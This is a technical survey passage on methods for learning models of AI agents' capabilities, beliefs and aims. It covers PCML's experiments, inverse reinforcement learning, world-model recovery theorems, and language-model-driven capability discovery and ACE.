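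The same issue limits Theorem 4, under which the variational distance between the learned model and the true one falls to zero as the number of samples grows without limit. The proof requires the number of samples to grow for every pair of a state and an intent. After 25 runs, an estimated probability near 0.5 is typically off by about 0.1, and PCML has no rule for testing the same pair again to improve the estimate. The proof also relies on separate outcome counts for each state. Two states can have the same possible outcomes with different probabilities, as when the café robot picked up cans from low and high tables. A single estimate for both states would stay wrong however many runs it included.

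### When the records contain errors

The theorems also assume that the recorded states are correct, but a camera or classifier that translates pictures into statements will sometimes make mistakes. Jewett and colleagues point out that many learning methods discard a hypothesis as soon as one observation contradicts it, so a single misreading can eliminate the correct one. PCML's two models are complete with respect to the data, so they must allow every recorded transition, including false ones. If the classifier wrongly reports a broken lamp in one of 25 runs, the learned model will give that outcome a probability of 4%. Further runs will reduce that figure, but never to zero. The error also changes the set of outcomes for that state, so PCML may group it separately from states in which the robot behaves the same way.

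OHCAM handles such errors by lowering a hypothesis's probability each time it makes a wrong prediction, without ruling it out. It starts with the simplest conditions and adds a statement only when the data justify the complexity. When Jewett and colleagues corrupted 10% of the observations, random errors were usually not enough to make OHCAM learn a false effect. They also tested it on a real robot arm with an error rate of about 5%. After 250 actions, it had learned a model good enough to solve all 15 test problems. This approach would be harder to apply to PCML's agents, because their actual behavior, not just the observations of it, can vary from one run to the next. A broken lamp that appears once in 25 runs could be a misreading or a rare accident, and the evaluator would have to look at the recording to find out which.

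## What the December 2025 experiments found

Bramblett and colleagues tested PCML on agents in eight small simulated worlds and compared it with a version that picked its queries at random. PCML generally learned an accurate model sooner, but its advantage was much smaller when the agent behaved erratically.

### The agents and the tests

The agents ranged from a conventional planning program to language models:

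| World | Agent | What the agent does | Learning runs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | a program trained by reinforcement learning | collects ingredients and prepares dishes | 5 | 3 hours |
| MiniGrid | GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI | crosses a grid with locked doors and lava | 5 | 12 hours |
| SayCan | a simulated robot controlled by Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta | moves four blocks and a cup on a table | 5 | 2 days |
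| Blocksworld | LAO\*, a planning algorithm from 2001 | stacks blocks | 10 | 2 days |
| Tireworld | LAO\* | drives between six places, with an 80% chance of a flat tyre on each trip | 10 | 2 days |
| Probabilistic Elevators | LAO\* | operates lifts | 10 | 2 days |
| Rendered Blocksworld | Phi-4-multimodal, a vision-language model from Microsoft | stacks three blocks, working from pictures | 10 | 2 days |

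The eighth world was an emergency-response problem called First Responders, which also had ten learning runs and a two-day limit. PCML started from scratch in each run, so the spread between runs shows how much the result depended on luck.

The MiniGrid world is seven squares by seven, with a locked green door, a locked blue door, a blue key and several lava tiles. The agent must complete several steps in the right order to reach the far side. The vocabulary for this world gives the positions of the agent and the key only by quarter of the grid, such as north-west. In SayCan, the language model controls the robot's arm only by choosing from a list of ready-made skills, such as picking up the yellow block and placing it somewhere. An object detector locates the blocks.

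The random version built its models from the data in the same way as PCML. For each query, it drew a random sequence of 30 capabilities and ran it 25 times, whereas PCML searched for a policy of up to 20 capabilities and ran that 25 times. The comparison therefore measures the value of choosing what to ask the agent to do, but not the value of PCML's rule for choosing starting states. Both versions apparently used that rule, which belongs to a different step of the algorithm.

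Bramblett and colleagues scored the models by running each agent through 1,000 new episodes of 10 to 30 capabilities and calculating the variational distance between what happened and what the pessimistic model predicted.

### How much the chosen queries helped

PCML-S, the sampled version, had about 60% lower error than random exploration in MiniGrid and about 20% lower error in SayCan. In Overcooked, PCML-E, the exact version, did better than PCML-S, with 60% lower error than random exploration. Bramblett and colleagues attribute this to Overcooked's search tree, where states seldom repeated, so sampling them saved little computation.

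These are relative differences, so a 60% reduction could take the error from 0.50 to 0.20 or from 0.05 to 0.02, and a user would care much more about the first.

The random version did especially badly in First Responders, where its error stayed above 0.6. The agent can reach some situations in that world only through particular sequences of capabilities. PCML found those sequences consistently, but random exploration did not. Suppose an agent has ten capabilities and must use three particular ones in a row to reach some state. A random sequence of 30 has 28 places where those three could begin, and the chance of a match at each place is one in a thousand, so the sequence reaches the state about 3% of the time. Failing to reach a state also raises the measured error substantially. The pessimistic model predicts that nothing will happen there, and if the agent always does something, the gap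 is 1, the largest possible.

In Blocksworld, random exploration needed 19 times as many capability executions as PCML to reach the same error. It was competitive early on, probably because almost any test provides new information at the start. Later, the remaining untested situations are few and hard to reach by chance. The factor of 19 therefore applies only at that level of error, and an evaluator who accepts a less accurate model would save fewer executions by using PCML.

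The Blocksworld figure also comes from a simpler learning problem than those in MiniGrid and SayCan. Each Blocksworld record stopped at the first change in the abstract state, so the model covers only the agent's first visible move towards an intent, whereas records in MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked covered whole attempts. For the language-model agents in MiniGrid and SayCan, the published results are error reductions of 60% and 20%. Converting these into a number of runs saved would require knowing how quickly the random version's error was falling. It would be a mistake to expect a 19-fold saving with agents like these.

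### Why erratic agents reduce the advantage

A distinguishing query works only if the agent reaches the state where the two models disagree. The SayCan robot often does something other than what it was asked, and Bramblett and colleagues say this reduces the information each query yields. If a query depends on two preparatory steps and the robot manages each one 6% of the time, the chance that at least one of 25 runs completes both is only 9%. Phi-4 in Rendered Blocksworld was similarly erratic, and Bramblett and colleagues say this made systematic planning nearly impossible for that agent.

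An erratic agent may also make random exploration more effective. A robot that knocks over towers and picks up the wrong blocks reaches many different states whatever the evaluator asks, so the evaluator has less need to steer it.

The small difference in SayCan may come partly from how Bramblett and colleagues measured error. They compared a sample of the agent's behaviour with a sample drawn from the learned model, so even a perfect model would show some error, as in the comparison of QACE with GLIB. If an agent does one of two things with equal probability, the two frequencies would typically differ by about 0.06 after 100 trials. This noise affects both PCML and the random version, and it is greater when the agent is erratic. Suppose noise contributes 0.30 to both scores, and real mistakes add 0.20 for the random version and 0.10 for PCML. The total error is then only 20% lower for PCML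 (0.40 instead of 0.50), even though its error from real mistakes is half as large.

In both Probabilistic Elevators and Rendered Blocksworld, PCML's error fell quickly at first, then levelled off once it had found every transition the agent could produce. In Probabilistic Elevators, the agent could do little to reach informative states on purpose, and most runs ended where the two models already agreed. Bramblett and colleagues regard the levelling off as consistent with PCML's design, since it does not set out to repeat known transitions. The experiments do not include a version that starts repeating transitions once it has found them all.

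### What the learned models revealed

Bramblett and colleagues also published some of the rules that PCML learned:

| Agent | Intent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | go to the north-west quarter | succeeded 10% of the time, and as a side effect picked up a key and opened a door that it did not need |
| MiniGrid | get the blue key, which is in the south-west quarter | succeeded 80% of the time from the north-west, and failed when it started near the key |
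| SayCan | put the green block on the yellow block | succeeded about 6% of the time, picked up the entire tower 40% of the time, and otherwise made various errors, such as unstacking or knocking down blocks |
| LAO\* | place block A | put it on block C if nothing was on C, and otherwise on block B |

The blue key is the clearest example of how a pass rate depends on where the tests start. The agent would pass 80% of the tests if they all started in the north-west, and about 40% if half started there and half near the key. If a tester put the agent close to the key to make the task easier, it might pass none. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which presents a method for predicting AI performance across tasks, reports that the same model can score above 90% on less demanding tests and below 15% on more demanding ones. But ranking the tests by difficulty would not have helped here, because most people would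 expect the nearer start to be easier.

This example also shows why the choice of starting state matters. The agent reached the north-west only one time in ten, so a query that started elsewhere would get there in only two or three of its 25 runs. PCML can start a query in a state that an earlier run reached, so all 25 runs can begin in the north-west.

A pass rate would not show that the agent needlessly used a key to unlock a door. In a real building, someone might mind the unlocked door more than a failed errand.

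A user who saw the SayCan robot's 6% score would know not to rely on it for stacking, but a developer would not know what to fix. Bramblett and colleagues traced some of the errors to the object detector, which often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. A developer could start by fixing the detector without changing the language model, and a user could try spacing the blocks further apart. The robot's low success rate also makes the capability easy to miss. There is a 21% chance that it fails all 25 attempts, which would leave PCML with no evidence that it can stack these blocks at all.

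A pass rate for the LAO\* planner would count placing a block on B and placing it on C as equally successful, but a user who needs to keep C clear could see the problem from the learned rule. Bramblett and colleagues attribute the behaviour to how the planner breaks ties between equally good plans. They acknowledge that PCML can't yet distinguish such a preference from a real limitation, so the rule doesn't show whether the planner can't put A on B while C is clear or just never does. Testing the more specific intent "block A is on block B" would answer this.

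These descriptions come more from how PCML models behaviour than from how it chooses queries. The random version builds the same kind of model, so it might have found the same rules with enough time. A person who watched recordings of the MiniGrid agent would probably have noticed the needless door. Bramblett and colleagues do not report which rules random exploration missed.

### A weak opponent

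Bramblett and colleagues compared PCML only with random exploration, and they used an inefficient form of it. The random version drew one sequence and ran it 25 times. If the agent behaves predictably, the last 24 runs add almost no information. Drawing a new sequence for every run would have explored far more states. In the example with ten capabilities and a chain of three, one random sequence reaches the target state about 3% of the time, but 25 different sequences have about a 50% chance of reaching it at least once. Some of the 19-fold saving in Blocksworld may therefore come from the random method's repeated runs.

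A slightly more sophisticated baseline would have been more informative, such as always asking for the intent the agent has tried least often in its current state. This rule also seeks out untested cases, but without tree search or planning ahead. If PCML beat it by a wide margin, that would be good evidence that planning several steps ahead helps. If the two performed equally well, an evaluator could use the simpler rule.

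Bramblett and colleagues name several earlier methods that learn by choosing their own tests, including GLIB and Verma and colleagues' QACE, but ran none of them. They explain that these methods learn about low-level actions rather than the high-level capabilities that matter to users. But an evaluator could give QACE the list of intents that PCML found. Although QACE's conditions can't contain an "or", the comparison would help show how much of PCML's accuracy comes from its more flexible conditions and how much from its queries.

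### What the error figures leave out

The variational distance weights every transition equally, so methods that cover many situations score better, and PCML's search is designed to do this. A user who needs accurate probabilities in only a few common situations might notice less difference between PCML and random exploration.

To focus on what the agents can do, Bramblett and colleagues removed every rule under which the agent never achieves its intent, and every capability the agent never achieved, before scoring the models. The reported errors are therefore a poor measure of how well PCML learns what an agent does when it is bound to fail. A buyer may most want to check that part of the model if the robot breaks things during attempts that cannot succeed.

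The evaluation episodes also used the same vocabulary as the learned models, so the error figures cannot show whether that vocabulary is missing a statement. If the MiniGrid agent always got the key from one square in the north-west and never from another, the model could score well and still be wrong about either square.

At least in the smaller worlds, it should be possible to calculate the LAO\* planner's true model exactly, because the rules of those worlds contain the probability of each outcome and the planner's policy determines its choices. PCML's error could then be measured without sampling noise. For language models, the only practical option is to estimate the true behaviour from samples. An exact figure for even one of the planner's worlds would indicate how much of the error elsewhere is noise.

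### Small worlds and models that do not generalise

The worlds in these experiments are tiny compared with the settings where people use agents. Three blocks can form only 13 arrangements of towers, four can form 73, and ten can form almost 59 million. With ten blocks, an evaluator could test only a small fraction of the arrangements, so the model would have to apply what it had learned about some blocks to the others.

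Planning researchers normally achieve this with a lifted model, whose rules have placeholders instead of particular objects, like the earlier rule for loading any package into any truck. An early version of PCML converted its models to this form, with poor results. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quarters but not from others, even when the quarters were connected in the same way. A rule with placeholders has to predict the same result for all quarters connected in the same way. Bramblett and colleagues concluded that the agents' capabilities were "not liftable" and kept the models that refer to particular objects. They give no error figures for the lifted models.

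Lifting works better for the effects of a robot's basic actions. OHCAM, the method of Jewett and colleagues, can learn rules with placeholders for any object of a given type because a gripper closes the same way on every similar block. A language model's skill at a task may depend on details that make no physical difference, such as which corner of the grid it starts in.

The failure may also be partly due to the vocabulary. Two quarters of the grid can have the same connections but lava in different places, and a vocabulary that locates the agent only by quarter cannot express this difference. If lava between the agent and the key caused the failures, a vocabulary with a statement about it might have allowed a single rule for all quarters. Bramblett and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear whether the agent's behaviour has no general pattern or has one that the vocabulary could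 not describe.

The language models in these experiments are also small and date from 2024 and 2025. A stronger agent would probably achieve its intents more often, so more of PCML's queries would reach their targets. People would also use it in much larger environments, where learning about each object separately would soon become impractical.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Six of PCML's seven inventors have since returned to the problem of generalisation, with a talk entitled "Autonomous Assessment of Generalizability of AI Agent Capabilities" listed for 28 June in the schedule of ICAPS's *Workshop on Generalization in Planning (GenPlan)* (2026). The PCML paper was still a preprint that month. By December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or an account of using PCML outside the group that developed it.

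All the published results, including those for the SayCan robot, come from simulators. The group's laboratory at Arizona State University also has three physical robots. Its director, Siddharth Srivastava, says in The State Press' *ASU's AAIR Lab increases autonomous robot reasoning* (2026) that experiments on real robots often expose assumptions that researchers must deal with before anyone can rely on a system. A simulator can return to an earlier state with one command, but with a real robot, someone would have to put every block back by hand 25 times per query.

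*ATLAS* (2026) provides some separate evidence that readable models of such agents are useful. It studies agents that do penetration testing, which means trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. A language model translates records of the agents' work into a simpler vocabulary, and an algorithm that, like L\*, learns automata then builds a probabilistic model from the translated records. These models showed where the agents looped, where their next step depended on what they had just found, and which strategies succeeded. Other language models could also use them for planning. PCML needs someone to supply a vocabulary, so combining it with *ATLAS*, which gets its vocabulary from a language model, might reduce the preparation required.

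## Choosing goals and settings to reveal an agent's beliefs and aims, to June 2026

PCML's models describe what an agent does but not why. If a robot never goes to its charger, it may not value being charged, have the wrong location for the charger, or be bad at getting there. The reason affects how the robot responds to changes. Correcting its map might get it to start charging if it had the wrong location, but not if it doesn't value charge. Behaviour depends on aims, beliefs and competence, so researchers usually assume two of the three and choose tests that reveal the third.

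### Inferring what the agent values

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who knows how the environment works infers an agent's reward function, which gives each state a number. The observer assumes that the agent acts competently to collect as much reward as it can, with later rewards usually counting for less.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reasons for this. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what the agent should do, so no experiment can detect the difference or needs to. A reward function that gives every state the same number also fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. The remaining ambiguity comes from the experiment, and a better experiment can remove it.

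Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a place x and stays there. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on another place, y, on some of the shortest paths. Starting the agent from more places doesn't help, because the two explanations can predict the same move from every square. The observer has to move the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route reveals that y is worth something. In another, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 20%, as in Amin and Singh's experiments, and the distances are exactly 11 and four, then y must be worth at least about 21% as much as x.

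An observer who could build any environment would need surprisingly few of them to learn how much an agent values each state. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each environment. Then, for every other state, they offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent takes the gamble at a 60% chance of the best state but not at 50%, the state's value lies between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from worst to best. Repeatedly halving this range gives the value to any desired accuracy. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1%, the procedure takes about 27 environments, but the observer must see the agent's choice in every state of each one, or about 27,000 choices in total.

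Real observers usually can't rearrange the world this freely, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only add or remove walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. In each round, a greedy rule compared ten candidate mazes and picked the one expected to rule out the most reward functions. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. The best single-maze method had an error above 5.

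### Choosing where to watch

Within one environment, choosing starting states can still save effort. According to *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lopes and colleagues first brought active learning to inverse reinforcement learning by asking what the agent would do in the states where its action was hardest to predict. The 2025 paper instead uses Lindley's expected information gain to favour states expected to be informative about the reward. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers an observer who must explore an unknown environment while learning about the reward.

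Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity in the reward, but not how to choose environments so that the observer needs few demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing them. The method first cycles through all the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in at least one of the environments.

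They proved that, after the first phase, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are to choose from. The error is the most that someone would lose, in any of those environments, by planning with the estimated reward instead of the true one. An environment outside the set may add further error that no number of demonstrations inside the set can remove. For example, if the charger works in every test building, the observer may never learn what the robot would give up to reach a working one.

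In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing environments from the start reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. The version with the initial phase, which the proof requires, took about 60 to catch up. Choosing gave no advantage when all the environments revealed the same things about the reward.

The method often chose mazes where the agent could not reach any goal. Villin and colleagues explain that the agent then wandered evenly, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same to it. A suite of solvable tasks would leave out these mazes. The inference depends on a model of how randomly the agent acts when it has nothing to gain, and the agents in these experiments followed that model exactly.

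### Inferring what the agent believes

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reverse the problem. The evaluator sets the agent's goals, so they are known, and uses the agent's choices to work out how the environment responds to actions.

Suppose that a robot's "dock" command, given in the hallway, puts it on the charger with probability 0.5. The evaluator wants to recover this number from the robot's choices alone, so it offers the robot a goal that the robot can achieve in either of two ways:

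- First use the command "dock". Then try docking from the hallway 25 times, with at most 12 successes.
- First use the command "wait". Then try docking from the hallway 25 times, with more than 12 successes.

The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its first command depends on the docking rate it expects. The evaluator repeats the question with thresholds other than 12 to find where the robot switches from one option to the other.

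How informative the switch is depends on how competent the robot is. Richens and colleagues define an agent's failure rate by comparing it with the best possible agent. A failure rate of 0.1 means that, for every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the best achievable chance. For the docking robot, this leaves almost no freedom:

| Threshold | Chance of that many successes or fewer | Chance of more | What the robot can choose |
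|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | more |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 | that many or fewer |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.21 | that many or fewer |

The robot first chooses "that many or fewer" at a threshold of 12 or 13. The algorithm subtracts a half from that threshold and divides by 25, which gives an estimate of 0.46 or 0.50. If the failure rate were 0.5, the robot could first choose "that many or fewer" at any threshold from 11 to 14, so the estimate could range from 0.42 to 0.54.

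The theorem gives a general limit on the error:

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *P* is the true probability, *P̂* is the estimate, *δ* is the failure rate and *n* is the goal depth, the number of steps in the goal. Each docking attempt counts as two steps (return to the hallway and dock, then get the required result), and the opening command adds one, so a goal with 25 attempts has a depth of 51. With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105. Halving that limit requires goals about four times as deep.

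Rare outcomes need goals that cover more attempts. If docking knocks over a lamp once in fifty attempts, 25 attempts will probably pass without an accident. A robot that knew the exact rate would therefore bet on no accidents, and the evaluator would conclude that docking never knocks over lamps. Betting on at least one accident becomes the better choice only at 35 attempts.

The evaluator needs only the robot's first command each time, so a question can take a single step in the simulator. Richens and colleagues note that a binary search can find the switching point, which takes about five questions for 25 attempts. But the algorithm must go through every combination of a state, an action and a result. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations, which would take about 10,000 questions. The search is adaptive within each combination, but the method doesn't select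 the combinations most worth asking about.

### Why the goals need more than one step

If the evaluator asks only for a result on the next step, the robot's choices reveal no probabilities. If the goal is to be on the charger after one command, a robot that chooses "dock" over "wait" shows that docking is at least as likely to get it there, but docking might work 1% of the time or always. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on all such goals puts no limit on any single probability, because the agent only has to know which action is best, not how good it is. Longer goals reveal the size of a probability because the agent has to compare it with a known number, such as 12 successes out of 25.

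### What the experiments found

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned about the environment from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities was as follows:

| Steps in the agent's training | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
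|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped at first and then made almost no difference. The remaining error probably came from gaps in the agents' own knowledge, since it was five times smaller for the agents with the most training.

Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so its failure rate as the theorem defines it was 1, and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked because the agents did well enough on average. However, the agents were well suited to the method, since each was a planning program that stored an explicit model of its environment and used it to decide which bet to take. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover such a model from the agent's choices. The claim that agents without an explicit model must contain the same information rests on the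 proof, which requires a level of competence that these agents lacked.

### Random choices and partial views

The original theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent chooses at random, the evaluator must ask each question repeatedly to see which first action is more common. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would get at least half the best achievable chance of success without knowing anything. For the docking example, the limit on the error rises from 0.105 to 0.19.

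Under partial observation, the theorem holds even for an agent that sees nothing. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the hallway and try to dock as often as required. The only thing it needs to know is the docking rate, which it uses to place the first bet. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred to what the agent sees instead of the true state, a blind agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about its environment. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a robot with a poor camera whose instructions refer to what the camera shows.

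Cifuentes also simplified the questions. A goal such as "at most 12 successes in 25 attempts" covers nearly 17 million sequences of success and failure. In his version, the agent chooses between two sequences, such as one success or three failures in a row. A perfect agent that prefers one success to three failures, but two failures to one success, must be facing a success rate between 0.32 and 0.38. As the goals get deeper, the error shrinks faster than the original theorem guarantees. Richens and colleagues' simplified algorithm already used questions of this kind, but they had only a weaker guarantee for it.

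### Testing the competence assumption

Competence at every goal is a demanding requirement. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on its goal and current state, its failure rate eventually exceeds any fixed level short of total failure as goals get deeper. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does a step 99% as well as possible has only 37% of the best achievable chance of doing it 100 times in a row. The original theorem guarantees any accuracy the evaluator wants if the agent handles deep enough goals, but agents of this kind eventually stop meeting its conditions.

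Lu and colleagues therefore check competence one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly *r* successes and exactly *r* + 1, for each *r* in turn. Given an assumed failure rate, its answers confine the probability to a range. If the true probability lies in that range, they certify the transition. The new limit on the error is tighter than the original when the failure rate is small. In one comparison with *n* = 100, it was 0.67 percentage points instead of 5.31. But part of the limit depends only on the failure rate, so deeper goals can't remove it. At a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, about three percentage points remain.

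The check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it. An evaluator with a simulator can estimate it by running the action many times. That evaluator can learn how the environment works without the agent, but the check still shows where the agent's choices match reality and where they don't. The check uses only first actions, so an agent that bets correctly and then carries out the plan badly could pass it.

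To test whether certified transitions matter in practice, Lu and colleagues built a maze with 625 positions. They put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Like the agents in the 2025 experiments, it planned with an explicit model learned from limited experience, so gaps in the model led directly to bad routes. That link might be weaker in an agent that mixes planning with habits.

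### What the recovered model leaves out

The recovered model describes the effects of primitive actions, such as using "dock" in the hallway, so it is not a capability model like PCML's. Two robots with the same hardware and the same accurate beliefs would produce the same recovered model, even if one unlocked doors unnecessarily. An owner who wants to know how often the robot will clean the kitchen still has to ask it to do so repeatedly and count the successes.

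The recovered model describes either the world or the agent's beliefs, depending on the assumptions about the agent. If the agent is competent in the real environment, the method recovers the real probabilities. Richens and colleagues also give a version that requires only that the agent act consistently with its own model, and this version recovers that model, including its mistakes. If the robot's choices imply a docking rate of 0.8 and the simulator gives 0.5, the robot may believe the wrong rate or may be bad at working out which bet to take. Lu and colleagues proved that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent.

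Even accurate beliefs about one setting may not be enough to predict choices in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the patients observed so far, treatment A works for 60% and treatment B for 40%. The AI knows these rates and how often each result occurs with good blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at a good level.

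Two models of cause and effect fit all the earlier data exactly. In one, treatment A works for 80% of the new patients and treatment B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past decisions which model it relies on, or predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues work out when past behaviour rules out a choice, and here it rules out neither. No number of further records from the same kind of patient would help. The evaluator would have to show the AI simulated patients who take the second drug and see what it prescribes.

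## Language models as the questioner, 2025 and 2026

In the medical example, someone has to think of patients who take a second drug before anyone can test the AI on them. PCML could not produce that test unless the drug was already in its vocabulary, because it builds every query from a fixed set of statements. A language model can propose the test in plain language, then write the program that runs it and grades the answer. However, the result is not guaranteed to be informative. A language model may pick a test only because it looks interesting, whereas PCML picks a query because two models of the agent predict different results for it.

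### Looking for new kinds of task

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model, the scientist, write tests for another, the subject. The system repeats four steps:

1. The scientist reads a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes code to set and mark them. It also checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
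3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks. The system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, served as both the questioner and the model being tested for 5,000 rounds. It produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter, at about ten cents each. Some failures were surprising. When told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and change "dog" to "cat", GPT-4o did the first two but did not change "dog". Yet it solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks valid and mostly agreed with the automatic marking, though it was slightly too generous and less reliable on the hardest tasks.

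The filter selects for novelty, and a novel test can still provide little information. Asking a strong model to add up a shopping bill may be unlike any test in the archive, but if everyone can predict the result, the expected information gain is close to zero. Repeating an old type of task that the subject solves about half the time could provide more. The difficulty adjustment in the second step may help by steering the scientist away from tasks that are far too easy, but the system never calculates how uncertain a result is.

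The results also depend on which model asks the questions. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, 2,873 tasks passed the filter, more than twice as many, and they included more abstract and interdisciplinary ones. There is also no obvious stopping point, since about a fifth of GPT-4o's own proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds. PCML's rule of stopping after 20 queries without new information would hardly ever apply to a questioner that can always invent another kind of puzzle.

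### A map of capabilities

ACE (Active learning for Capability Evaluation), also from 2025, adds a measure of uncertainty. A language model first divides a subject such as mathematics into areas and lists capabilities in each, such as "modular exponentiation" or "Bayesian inference". A capability here is a topic on which a model gets a score, without the conditions and outcomes that PCML records. The language model then writes and solves tasks for each topic. In mathematics, this produced 78 capabilities and 8,529 tasks, about 109 per capability.

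People checked 180 of the problems and solutions by hand and found that eight of the solutions were wrong. ACE's automatic check had rejected seven of these, but also 14 correct ones.

Testing a model on all 78 capabilities is feasible, but testing it on thousands would be expensive, so ACE tests some and predicts the model's scores on the rest. A text encoder converts each capability's name, area and description into 512 numbers. A second program reduces these to two, which give the capability's position on a map. If the map places similar topics close together, a model's score on one capability should help predict its scores on nearby ones.

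ACE makes the predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the scores as a smooth surface over the map. At every point it gives a predicted score and a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. How smooth the surface is depends on a function known as the kernel. In a common choice, the correlation between the scores of two capabilities at distance *d* is

$$k(d)=\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

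where *ℓ* is the distance over which scores stay similar. If the evaluator tests one capability and measures its score exactly, the variance there falls to zero. At distance *ℓ* it falls to 63% of its original value, and at 2*ℓ* it is still 98%.

ACE uses two rules for choosing the next capability. The first, which David MacKay proposed in 1992, goes where the variance *V* is greatest:

$$x_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{x}\,V(x)$$

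The second, from David Cohn in 1996, goes where a test should leave the lowest average variance over the whole map:

$$x_{\text{next}}=\arg\min_{x}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'}V(x'\mid x)$$

Here *V*(*x′* | *x*) is the variance that would remain at *x′* after a test at *x*, and *N* is the number of capabilities in the average.

Suppose nine untested capabilities in linear algebra sit close together, each with a variance of 0.8, and one on Egyptian fractions sits alone with a variance of 1. MacKay's rule picks Egyptian fractions. If the measurement is exact, this lowers the total variance from 8.2 to 7.2. Suppose also that the scores of any two linear algebra capabilities have a correlation of 0.9. Testing one then removes all of its variance and 81% of the variance of the other eight, so the total falls to 2.2. Cohn's rule therefore picks linear algebra.

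Neither rule uses the scores directly. In a Gaussian process, the variance depends on where the tests were, not on their results. If the kernel's settings stayed fixed, the evaluator could plan the whole series of tests in advance and use the same series for every model. The results affect the choice only when the evaluator uses them to re-estimate settings such as *ℓ*. ACE's selection is therefore closer to designing a well-spread fixed task suite than to the questioning loop of the first section, where each answer affects what to ask next.

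### Does choosing beat chance?

ACE's developers compared the two rules using the scores of o3-mini, an OpenAI model. They split the 78 capabilities in half, let each rule choose tests from one half, and measured how well the Gaussian process predicted scores in the other. Each rule started with two randomly chosen capabilities. Prediction error fell at a similar rate under both rules, but Cohn's rule more quickly reduced the variance, which measures the Gaussian process's uncertainty. On an artificial curve, where the scores did follow a smooth function, Cohn's rule reduced both error and variance.

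A larger version of ACE, with 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks, tested fewer than half of the capabilities and came within 0.01 of exhaustive evaluation in root-mean-square error, an average that gives more weight to large errors. This result alone doesn't show how much of the reduction in testing comes from choosing the tests, because randomly selected capabilities would also spread across the map, and the Gaussian process could fill in the gaps between them. The experiment with o3-mini doesn't show this either, because it compared the two rules only with each other.

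*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares active and random choice of robot trials at equal budgets, fitting a statistical model to the results of up to 100 trials on each of three tasks. Random choice did well, but most of the active methods matched or exceeded it, and they typically reached its lowest error with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The saving rose to 50 to 65 trials on a measure that scores the whole predicted distribution of results and not just the average. The error levelled off above zero for every method, so active choice reduced the number of trials needed to reach the same imperfect model.

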